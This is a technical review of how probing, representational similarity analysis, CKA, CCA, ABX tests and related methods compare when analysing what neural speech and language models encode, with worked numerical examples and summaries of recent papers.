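# Do probing, similarity and decoding methods agree about what neural language and speech models encode?

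## What the methods measure and what agreement would mean

Probing, similarity analysis and decoding are methods for finding out what a neural network encodes about language. A network that processes text or speech turns each piece of input into long lists of numbers. Nobody has labelled those numbers "vowel", "noun" or "animal", so researchers have to infer what they encode. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict a linguistic label from the numbers. In similarity analysis, they check which inputs get similar numbers. Decoding is the broader term for predicting any property of the input from the numbers, and it includes probing. Because studies use different methods, comparing their results requires knowing whether the methods would have given the same answer about the same network.

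### Models, layers and activations

Most text language models learn by predicting the next word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the process. The model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token gets a vector, which a stack of layers updates by mixing in information from other tokens. This design is called the Transformer. An output layer then turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.

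Self-supervised speech models learn from audio without transcripts. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained one such model by grouping short slices of audio into clusters, hiding stretches of each recording, and having the model predict the cluster labels of the hidden parts. The other model that recurs in this literature, wav2vec 2.0, is trained to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch from among false candidates. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained both kinds at the usual base size. In these models, seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into one vector for every 20-millisecond slice, or frame. Twelve Transformer layers, whose vectors have 768 numbers each, then update each frame's vector using the others.

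A phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words, lasts about 65 milliseconds on average, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026). The three phonemes of the spoken word "cat" therefore fill about ten frames, and every Transformer layer holds about ten vectors for the word. Each vector is an activation, or representation. A text model would normally treat the written word as a single token, with one activation per layer.

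Those ten vectors could encode the word's sounds, its meaning, or both. As Huo and Dunbar point out, a spoken "cat" is an instance of both the sound sequence /kæt/ and a noun for a furry four-legged animal. It is hard to tell which a vector encodes, because anyone who knows the sounds can usually work out the word and therefore its meaning. The vectors also reflect the speaker's voice, the pitch, the microphone and the neighbouring words. For a researcher interested in phonemes, all of this is nuisance variation, meaning differences between activations that are unrelated to the property under study.

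Ten vectors are awkward to compare with the eight or twelve of another recording, so many studies pool them into one, usually by averaging each of the 768 numbers over the frames. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, also used a learned version, a weighted average:

$$\text{Pool}(h)=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(w^\top h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(w^\top h_j)}$$

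Here $h_t$ is the activation at time $t$, and $w$ is a vector of weights tuned to optimise the final score, whereas plain averaging has no weights to tune. Both versions discard the order of the frames, though each frame's vector may contain information about neighbouring frames. Other studies skip pooling and treat each frame as a separate item. The choice of whether and how to pool comes before the choice between probing and similarity, and it can change the result of either.

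### Probes, decoding and output readout

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model trained to find the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of target features that researchers have defined independently of the system. For "cat" the procedure runs like this. Researchers play many recordings to the speech model, whose weights they freeze, and save the activations of one layer. They label every frame with its phoneme: /k/, then /æ/, then /t/. They fit a classifier on part of the data, and then count how often it picks the right phoneme on recordings that it has never seen. A linear probe computes one score per label as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and converts the scores into probabilities:

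$$P(y=k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top h+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h+b_j)}$$

The probe's trainable parameters are $w_k$ and $b_k$. Repeating the procedure for every layer gives a layer profile, the curve of the score from the bottom of the model to the top. A larger probe adds a hidden layer between the activation and the labels. For example, *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) used 256 hidden units, and also ran a linear probe on the phoneme task to check that the extra capacity was not producing the result.

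What counts as unseen data depends on the property being probed. When Tanibata and colleagues probed for whether a speaker's pitch was high or low for that speaker, they kept 6 of 20 speakers out of the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe could have memorised each person's usual pitch.

Raw accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the recordings that Huo and Dunbar analysed, the most common phoneme label covers 11.6% of frames, so a probe that always guessed it would be right 11.6% of the time. Chrupała and colleagues account for this baseline by reporting relative error reduction, the fraction by which the probe reduces the baseline's error rate. With a baseline accuracy of 11.6%, a probe that was right 55.8% of the time would halve the error and score 0.5.

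Language researchers often call probes diagnostic classifiers, a name that comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. Their networks read arithmetic spelled out in words, such as "five minus (two minus three)". After "three", a network that keeps a running total should hold the value 6, while one that works bracket by bracket should hold −1. Hupkes and colleagues argued that if a network computes a quantity, a classifier should be able to extract it from the network's internal state. They therefore trained classifiers to predict the sequence of values each strategy would produce, and compared the fit. They kept the classifiers linear because a diagnostic classifier should read off a value that is already there, without doing the arithmetic itself.

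The underlying idea is older and comes from brain research. Ivanova and colleagues trace it to studies of the early 2000s that predicted from brain activity what a person was seeing, and date its arrival in work on artificial networks to 2016, when several groups took it up. They also carry over a warning that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Everything the brain knows about a visual scene came through the eye, so an unlimited decoder could identify objects from the retina alone, and nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. The same holds for stacked layers. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer below, no layer can contain information about the input that the one below lacked. A rise in a probe's layer profile therefore cannot mean that new information has appeared. It means that information has become easier for this particular probe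 to extract. An overly flexible probe can even memorise arbitrary labels, which is why some studies add control tasks with random labels. And a successful probe leaves open whether the model itself ever uses what the probe found. (An encoding model runs the regression the other way, from linguistic features to activations.)

One form of decoding, output readout, uses the model's own predictions and so needs no new classifier. A researcher gives a text model the words "The cat near the dogs" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "sleeps" and "sleep" as the next word. If "sleeps" is regularly more probable in sentences of this kind, the model's predictions are sensitive to the subject's number, even when a misleading plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. Millière distinguishes this from asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical, since a correct reply also requires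 knowing what "grammatical" means. Output readout is harder to apply to a model like HuBERT, whose output layer was built to predict cluster labels rather than words.

### Similarity methods

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are within one system, then compares those similarities with the ones measured in another system. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which neuron, or to which point in a brain scan, so neuroscientists cannot match the two sets of measurements directly.

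For a speech model, the researcher takes $n$ recorded words and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ of the activations for every pair of words $i$ and $j$. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The next step is a second set of similarities $T_{ij}$ for the same pairs, taken from a linguistic description. The RSA score is the correlation between the two over all pairs:

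$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(S_{ij}-\bar S)(T_{ij}-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(S_{ij}-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(T_{ij}-\bar T)^2}}$$

Many papers start from dissimilarities, such as one minus the cosine. Doing that on both sides leaves the correlation unchanged.

The linguistic description determines what an RSA score measures. To compare phoneme sequences, Chrupała and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. By that measure, "cat" and "cap" have a similarity of 0.67, "cat" and "kitten" (/kɪtən/) 0.4, and "cap" and "kitten" 0.2. A description based on meaning would put "cat" and "kitten" close together and "cap" far from both. The same activations therefore get separate RSA scores for sound and meaning, and a positive score for meaning may arise partly because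 some words are alike in both. RSA can also compare individual frames, with $T_{ij}$ equal to 1 if two frames belong to the same phoneme and 0 otherwise. CKA and CCA are related methods that also score how alike two sets of activations are.

The ABX test reduces the comparison to three recordings. Let A be one recording of "cat", B a recording of "cut" and X another recording of "cat". The test succeeds if X lies closer to A than to B. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, a software library for such tests, define the score for a set $C$ of such triples as

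$$D=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(a,b,x)\in C}\left(\mathbb{1}[d(a,x)<d(b,x)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[d(a,x)=d(b,x)]\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Chance is 50%, and papers often report the error rate, $1-D$. Recordings of different lengths must first go through pooling or through an algorithm that stretches one to fit the other.

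The value of an ABX test depends largely on how the experimenter picks the triples. Poli and colleagues describe this choice with three terms. The test is ON the property that A and X share and B lacks, here the vowel. It is BY whatever stays the same in all three, such as the surrounding consonants. It is ACROSS whatever A and B share but X does not. In a test across speakers, one person says both A and B and a different person says X, so information about who is speaking does not help a model match X to A.

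Clustering scores cover whole categories at once. For each recording, the silhouette score compares $a$, its average distance to the other members of its own category, with $b$, its average distance to the nearest other category:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Averaged over all recordings, the score runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for categories that overlap at random. De Heer Kloots and colleagues first use linear discriminant analysis to fit a projection that keeps the directions in which the labelled categories differ most. They then compute the score on new data after applying this projection, rather than on the raw activations. Their method therefore combines a distance measure with a supervised step that learns from labels much as a probe does.

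| Method | Trainable parameters | Score when the property is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probe's weights | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label |
| Output readout | None beyond the model's own | 50% for a choice between two words |
| RSA | None, unless the pooling is learned | 0 |
| ABX test | None | 50% |
| Silhouette score on raw activations | None | About 0 |
| Silhouette score after a fitted projection | The projection | About 0 on new data |

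The last column gives an idealised floor, which is usually too low for speech. "Cat" and "cut" sound different, so almost any processing of the sound, even by an untrained network, will keep them somewhat distinct. Researchers therefore run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, called the untrained baseline. Chrupała and colleagues hold that a good method should give clearly different scores to the trained model and its random copy. De Heer Kloots and colleagues use a stricter comparison, a model of the same design trained on recordings without speech. That model has learned about sound in general, so any advantage the speech model has over it should come from training on speech.

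### Four senses of agreement

A probe accuracy of 80% and an RSA score of 0.3 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The two methods agree only if their results support the same conclusion, and there are at least four conclusions they could agree or disagree about.

The simplest kind of agreement is about whether a property is present at all. For example, two methods agree that phoneme information is present in a layer if each method's score is above its own baseline. The choice of baseline matters a lot, because a score can be well above chance but no better than the score from an untrained copy of the model.

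Agreement could also mean that the two methods give the same layer profile. A researcher who cares more about where phonemes are encoded than whether they are would compare the two methods' score curves across the twelve layers, including where they peak. The curves can match in shape even if one method's scores are low throughout.

Whether two methods agree about learning is a separate question. It depends on whether they show similar gaps in score between a trained model and its untrained copy. One method can score both highly, which suggests that training contributed little, while another scores the untrained copy low and the trained model much higher.

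Finally, the methods may rank models in the same order, which is what matters to an engineer choosing a model. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of agreement in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*. The usual benchmarks fix one type of probe for each task. Zaiem and colleagues retested the same speech models with a different type and correlated the two sets of results, using Pearson's coefficient for proportional differences and Spearman's for rank order. They applied the same reasoning to "headless" evaluations such as ABX, which use no trained probe.

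An invented example shows how a probe and RSA can disagree. Two speakers each record "cat" and "cut", making four recordings. In both a lower and an upper layer of a trained model, the activations differ along only two directions, one for the speaker and one for the word, at right angles to each other. In the lower layer, the speakers are 4 units apart and the words 3. In the upper layer, the speakers are 3 units apart and the words 4. Recordings that differ in both speaker and word are therefore 5 units apart in either layer, by Pythagoras' theorem. The probe is trained on one speaker and tested on the other, while RSA compares the distances between recordings with a description in which two recordings are alike if they contain the same word.

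| | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between speakers | 4 | 3 |
| Distance between words | 3 | 4 |
| Linear probe for the word | 100% | 100% |
| RSA with word identity | 0 | 0.87 |
| Silhouette score | 0 | 0.33 |
| ABX, speakers uncontrolled | 50% | 100% |
| ABX, across speakers | 100% | 100% |

In the best layer, the probe and RSA agree that the model distinguishes the two words. They disagree about the layer profile, which is flat for the probe and rises steeply for RSA. If both layers of the untrained copy have the same distances as the trained model's lower layer, the probe shows no effect of training, while RSA shows a gap of 0.87. If a second trained model also has those distances in both layers, the probe ranks the two trained models equally, while RSA ranks the first one higher.

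All the methods are correct here. The probe can give the speaker direction a weight of zero, but a distance counts every direction, so a large voice difference can swamp a smaller word difference even when the word difference is free of noise. Huo and Dunbar raise this objection to studies that rely on cosine similarity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, also point out that two classes can be separable under many different arrangements of the items, so a probe's success leaves the arrangement largely undetermined.

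The split also doesn't fall neatly between trained and untrained methods. The ABX test across speakers has no trainable parameters, yet it agrees with the probe in the lower layer. When A and B are in the same voice, X is 4 units from the right word and 5 from the wrong one. Without that control, half of the triples compare "cat" in another voice, 4 units away, with "cut" in X's voice, only 3 units away, so the test picks the wrong word.

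## Mathematical links between similarity scores and linear decoding

A probe and several distance measures gave different results on the same activations in the "cat" and "cut" example, but linear decoding and similarity scores are mathematically related. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives CKA and CCA by fitting linear decoders to two systems and averaging how well the decoders' outputs match. The derivation also shows where the two kinds of method differ.

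### From linear readouts to CKA and CCA

Suppose a researcher plays $M$ stimuli to a network and stores one layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, so that every column averages zero. The property to decode is a target $z$, a list of $M$ numbers, such as 1 for each recording that contains a certain vowel and −1 for each that does not. A linear readout predicts the target as $Xw$, a weighted sum of the columns. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights $w$ that maximise

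$$\frac{1}{M}z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G(X)\,w$$

The first term grows as the readout lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G(X)$ determines what it penalises. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\frac1M X^\top z=G(X)w$, and therefore

$$w^*=\frac1M\,G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$$

If $G(X)=C_X+\lambda I$, where $C_X=\frac1M X^\top X$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $I$ is the identity matrix, these are the weights of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. Ridge regression is a common probe for numerical properties.

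The output of the best readout is $Xw^*=K_Xz$, with $K_X=\frac1M XG(X)^{-1}X^\top$. A second system responds to the same stimuli with activations $Y$, and has its own best weights $v^*$ and its own matrix $K_Y$. It can be another layer, another network or a table of linguistic labels. Harvey and colleagues define the decoding similarity of the two systems as the inner product of their outputs:

$$\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=z^\top K_XK_Yz$$

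This number still depends on the target. A researcher could look for the target on which the two systems agree most, or least. The familiar scores come from averaging over random targets instead. Let the entries of $z$ be uncorrelated with variance 1, as if the researcher had labelled every stimulus +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Then the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$$

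where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. What remains is to choose the penalty. With $G(X)=bI$, which penalises only the size of the weights, $K_X$ is $XX^\top$ times a constant. Dividing the average by its value for each system compared with itself removes the constants and leaves linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

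Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of the activations for two stimuli, so CKA is the cosine between two tables of pairwise similarities and is closely related to RSA. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) state in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centring step.

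With $G(X)=C_X$, the penalty falls on the size of the output rather than the size of the weights. If both systems have $N$ dimensions and invertible covariance matrices, the normalised average becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^2$$

which is a common form of CCA. The numbers $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of $X$'s columns can reach with any weighted sum of $Y$'s. Each later one is the highest that remains among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

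| What the penalty falls on | $G(X)$ | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | $bI$ | Linear CKA |
| Size of the output | $C_X$ | CCA |
| Both | $C_X+\lambda I$ | Average difference between ridge readouts (the GULP distance) |

### The Procrustes bound

Another popular measure, the Procrustes distance, is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

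$$\mathcal P(X,Y)=\min_{R}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F$$

with $R$ running over all rotations and reflections. Harvey and colleagues compare it with the average squared difference between the two systems' readouts, $D^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2$. They first transform the activations to match the chosen penalty. If the scaling also gives $K_X$ and $K_Y$ a trace of 1, their result reads

$$\frac{\mathcal P^4}{\mathcal R}\;\le\;D^2\;\le\;\frac{4\mathcal P^2-\mathcal P^4}{\mathcal R}$$

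The participation ratio $\mathcal R$ is roughly the number of directions over which the difference between $K_X$ and $K_Y$ spreads. Under this scaling it is at least 2.

By the right-hand inequality, if the Procrustes distance is small, the average difference between readouts must also be small. Two systems with nearly the same shape therefore support nearly the same linear decoding. The reverse holds only when $\mathcal R$ is small. For example, if $D^2$ is 0.04 and $\mathcal R$ is 2, the squared Procrustes distance must lie between 0.02 and 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 2. If $\mathcal R$ is 50, it must lie between 0.59 and 1.41. The same average difference between readouts therefore goes with a close geometric match when $\mathcal R$ is 2 and a poor one when $\mathcal R$ is 50.

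### Why a probe and a similarity score are not interchangeable

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose, whereas CKA averages over every way of labelling the stimuli, almost all of them meaningless. There are $2^{100}$ ways to split 100 recordings into two groups, and "contains a vowel" counts for no more in the average than any other split. Harvey and colleagues point out that a researcher with a hypothesis can instead fix the labelling or average over a narrower set, but standard CKA does neither.

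CKA also gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. Kang and colleagues make this visible by writing both scores in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,a}\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\,\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\,\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CCA}=\frac{\sum_{i,a}\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2}{\min(N_X,N_Y)}$$

The vector $u_i$ is the pattern of the first system's $i$-th principal component across the stimuli, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to that component's variance. The vectors $w_a$ and the numbers $\mu_a$ are the corresponding quantities for the second system. Both scores add up how well the components match, but only CKA multiplies each match by the two components' variances.

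An example with four stimuli shows the consequence. Their activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The second number is the label, +1 or −1, and the first could represent the speaker's voice. This is an extreme version of the four recordings of "cat" and "cut".

A linear probe that gives the first number a weight of zero classifies all four stimuli correctly. For CKA, the two components have $\lambda$ values of 400 and 4, and only the weaker one matches the label, so

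$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}}\approx0.01$$

The ABX test is at chance, as in the lower layer of the "cat" and "cut" example, because half of the triples have a wrong-label item that shares the test item's first number. The test fails on all of these triples.

Standardising each dimension (dividing it by its standard deviation) turns every 10 into a 1. The two $\lambda$ values become equal, and CKA rises to $4/\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx0.71$.

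| | Raw activations | Standardised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Linear CKA with the label | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| ABX test | 50% | 75% |

The readout derivation explains the low CKA. With the penalty $bI$, the best weights for the label are $(0,1/b)$, and the output is $\pm1/b$. For a target that follows the first number, the best weights are $(10/b,0)$, and the output is $\pm100/b$, which is a hundred times as large. When the target is the label, the readout from the activations and the readout from the label column have a cosine of 1. In the average over random targets, the larger readout of the first number outweighs that match.

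A penalised probe is also partly subject to this effect. Ridge regression with $\lambda=10$ recovers 91% of the amplitude of a target that follows the first number, but only 9% of the label's amplitude. All four predictions still have the right sign, but with noisy data or a heavier penalty, a penalised probe may miss a weakly encoded property that an unpenalised one would find.

CKA stays below 1 even after standardisation, because the activations also encode something besides the label. If a layer has 768 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance and one of them is exactly the label, its CKA with the label is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.04. A low CKA with a single label can therefore simply mean that the layer encodes many other things. CCA, in the form Kang and colleagues use, is 1 in all of these cases, because some weighted sum of the activations reproduces the label exactly.

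One guarantee does hold for a single numerical label. In the formula above, each variance fraction is at most 1, and the squared matches add up to $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that unpenalised linear regression explains on the same stimuli. It follows that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\text{label})\le R^2$$

A high CKA with the label guarantees that a linear readout can recover it, while a low CKA leaves the question open.

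The guarantee applies to the stimuli used for fitting, but a probe's reported score comes from held-out stimuli. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are stimuli, regression will usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The derivation also covers only regression, whereas most phoneme and grammar probes use classifiers, an extension Harvey and colleagues leave for future work.

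The distances still contain the information a probe uses. *Use and usability*, a 2026 paper on concepts of representation, cites a result that the Euclidean distances between all pairs of stimuli are enough to predict how well a linear decoder can separate any two-way split of the stimuli. In the four-point example, the six distances fix the shape of a long, thin rectangle, and a straight line can separate its two long sides. Researchers lose information when they condense the whole table of distances into one correlation.

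### Dominant dimensions and anisotropy

Large language and speech models can have the same problem on a larger scale. In many trained Transformers, a few of the hundreds of numbers in each activation vary far more than the rest. If one dimension in a layer of 768 uncorrelated dimensions has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, that dimension accounts for 54% of the average squared distance between stimuli. CKA's denominator uses squared variances, and the dimension accounts for 99.9% of their sum. A label carried exactly by any other dimension would have a CKA of about 0.001 with the layer, although a linear probe could read it without error. If the dominant dimension followed loudness or a word's position in the sentence, CKA would mostly measure whether the other system also follows that property.

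Anisotropy is a related but separate problem in which a layer's activations all point in roughly the same direction, often because they share a large constant offset. Adding 100 to the first number of all four stimuli above gives (110, 1), (110, −1), (90, 1) and (90, −1). Every pair now has a cosine similarity above 0.999. Euclidean distances do not change, and neither does CKA, which subtracts the mean first.

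The offset can also make a property easier to detect. In the four-point example, an ABX test based on cosine scores 50% before the shift and 100% after it. The shift turns differences in the first number into differences in length, which cosine ignores, and leaves the label as the main difference in angle. A cosine-based result can thus depend on where the activations sit relative to zero, even though shifting them all together doesn't change the distances between them.

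Standardising the dimensions or switching to CCA stops large dimensions from dominating the score, but it also amplifies dimensions that contain mostly noise. A dimension may also be large because later layers rely on it, in which case it deserves its extra weight. A conclusion that holds with and without rescaling is therefore safer than one that needs a particular scaling. This matters for the probe and distance results for Dutch phonemes, which a later section covers.

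### Different activations behind the same function

Rescaling a dimension need not change a network's outputs. In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, which computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. The same rescaling turns the standardised activations in the example into the raw ones, and it lowers their CKA with the label from 0.71 to 0.01. More generally, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix $Q$. An unpenalised linear probe refitted to the new activations makes the same predictions as before, but similarity scores generally change.

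In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived and classified every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks. The most general solutions place almost no constraints on the hidden activations. For a network that learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. Least-squares solutions, which minimise the size of the overall input-output map, leave the hidden activations equally unconstrained.

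Of two other types, one minimises the total size of the hidden activations and the outgoing weights, and the other minimises the total size of both sets of weights. In both, the training data fully determine the similarities between stimuli, so the activations can differ only by a rotation.

Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random among solutions of the same type without changing the function each network computed. When a comparison involved a least-squares solution, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between two minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but two networks with the same function still scored less than perfectly if they minimised different norms. Linear regression from one network's activations to another's was no more reliable as a guide to function, since its score depended more on the types of solution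 than on whether the functions matched.

Whether RSA reflects function therefore depends on the kind of solution that training finds. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to small random changes in the weights forces a linear network into a minimum-norm solution, specifically the type with small activations and outgoing weights. They also proved that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forces the network into a minimum-norm solution.

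They also trained a nonlinear network on images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and it learned similarities that reflected the digit classes. They could still rearrange its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any class it predicted on the training set. This shows that such solutions exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. A small digit classifier is also weak evidence about a large speech model either way.

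### When RSA, CKA and ridge regression agree

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyses three further freedoms of this kind in nonlinear networks: scaling features, duplicating them and adding redundant ones. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use that analysis to establish when RSA, CKA and ridge regression must agree about two networks. The ridge regression predicts one network's activations from the other's.

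Their example of duplication shows how far apart the methods can be. Two networks compute the same function from the same two features. The first has $k$ copies of feature one and a single copy of feature two, and the second has the reverse. Each network divides the outgoing weight among the copies, so the outputs don't change. Linear regression predicts either network's activations perfectly from the other's. If the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA is

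$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2k}{k^2+1}$$

It is 1 for single copies, 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. RSA is also sensitive to the number of copies.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees an accurate ridge prediction. The converse fails, as the duplicated features show. To get agreement in both directions, they first correct the similarity scores, for instance by weighting each distinct feature equally regardless of its scale or number of copies. Corrected RSA and CKA both equal 1 if linear maps match the two networks exactly at two adjacent layers and neither network has redundant features. For approximate matches, the corrected scores approach 1 as the errors shrink.

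These conditions are demanding, and Transformers add a complication. Each Transformer layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream, which researchers often save as the layer's activations. Yamins and Nayebi find that, under their theory, individual features are meaningful inside the attention and feedforward parts of a layer but not in the residual stream. Correcting a score feature by feature is therefore hardest in the residual stream, where language and speech researchers would most often need to do it.

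In practice the uncorrected methods agree moderately well. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who found that across a collection of models, scores correlated at 0.73 between ridge and RSA, 0.67 between ridge and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. RSA and CKA tend to correlate because both depend on how features are scaled and how many copies of them there are. They differ because RSA leaves out each stimulus's similarity to itself and subtracts the average similarity between pairs, while CKA only centres the activations.

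The theory also predicts that, among networks good at a hard task, ridge scores will track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA. Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi reply that this study mixed trained networks with randomised ones, and that the theory doesn't apply to randomised networks. Their reply is plausible, but they leave testing their prediction to future work. Excluding untrained networks also matters for language research, which routinely compares trained models with untrained ones.

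The choice of stimuli can also make systems that are equally useful for a task look different in a similarity analysis. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) examines stimulus sets with a symmetry, in which a systematic shift can move the whole pattern of similarities from some stimuli to others. Two systems that differ by such a shift can have very different similarity tables but be equally useful for any task that respects the symmetry.

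Similarity scores can also be wrong in the other direction, staying the same when a network's internal organisation changes. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an added training objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks' similarity to ordinary networks was 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA, not statistically different from the similarity between ordinary networks (0.958 and 0.976). Bertram and colleagues also compared how the units were arranged when grouped by what they respond to. On this measure, ordinary networks scored 0.96 when compared with each other, but the specialised networks scored only 0.50 when compared with ordinary ones. The specialised networks also classified 28% of heavily blurred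 images correctly, against 32% for ordinary networks.

Like CKA, an unpenalised linear probe is unaffected when a rotation redistributes information among units. Agreement between such a probe and CKA is therefore no evidence about how information is distributed among individual units.

### Bias from small samples

All these formulas assume that the researcher has recorded every unit, which is usually true of an artificial network but almost never of a brain. Kang and colleagues showed that recording only some neurons makes both CKA and CCA too low on average. Sampling mixes the principal components with one another. Components with large variance change little, but those below a certain strength hardly resemble the originals. This reduces the matches $\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2$ and therefore the scores.

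Kang and colleagues checked the prediction on an image-recognition network, where they could compare samples with the full layer, and then applied the theory to recordings from the visual cortex of primates. They also proposed a correction that assumes the variances of the components fall off as a power law, estimates how fast, and infers the matches that the full population would have shown. It can recover only the strongest components.

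Bertram and colleagues, by contrast, found that 5% of the neurons in several mouse recordings could nearly reproduce the full population's RSA and CKA scores, even when they chose the neurons at random. The two findings are compatible if a few strong components dominated those recordings. A small sample would then preserve the score but could still lose weaker components, which might carry a less prominent linguistic property.

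Having few stimuli can instead inflate CKA. If two unrelated systems have random activations with far more dimensions than there are stimuli, all stimuli within each system are almost equally far apart. The two similarity tables then look alike, and CKA approaches 1. A high score from a few dozen words and 768 dimensions therefore means little until it is compared with scores from shuffled stimuli.

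### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, put probes and similarity scores into a single framework. They start from the idea that information counts only if a given kind of predictor can use it. For a given family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, the usable information that the activations hold about a property is

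$$L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}$$

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss the family can reach without the activations as input, and the second is the lowest it can reach with them. For a phoneme probe, the formula measures how much the activations improve prediction over the best guess from phoneme frequencies alone.

Almudévar and Ortega compare two systems by measuring how much of each system's variance a map from the other can reconstruct, and taking the lower result. The score depends on which maps they allow. In the four-point example, an unrestricted linear map reconstructs the standardised activations perfectly from the raw ones, and vice versa. A rotation with a single overall rescaling reconstructs only 60% of the variance in either direction. CKA between the two versions is 0.71.

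Almudévar and Ortega expected CKA and RSA to behave like the stricter comparison, because rotation and overall rescaling leave both scores unchanged. They tested this on image classifiers, as part of a study with 58 trained models and 12,459 pairs of layers. For fully connected networks, the rotation-and-rescaling measure accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA and 91% in RSA, but only 65% in SVCCA, a form of CCA that first discards weak components.

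A linear probe can reweight directions, which corresponds to allowing a wider set of maps between layers than CKA does. Allowing more maps can only raise the measured similarity, so two layers that differ under CKA may be equivalent under a linear probe.

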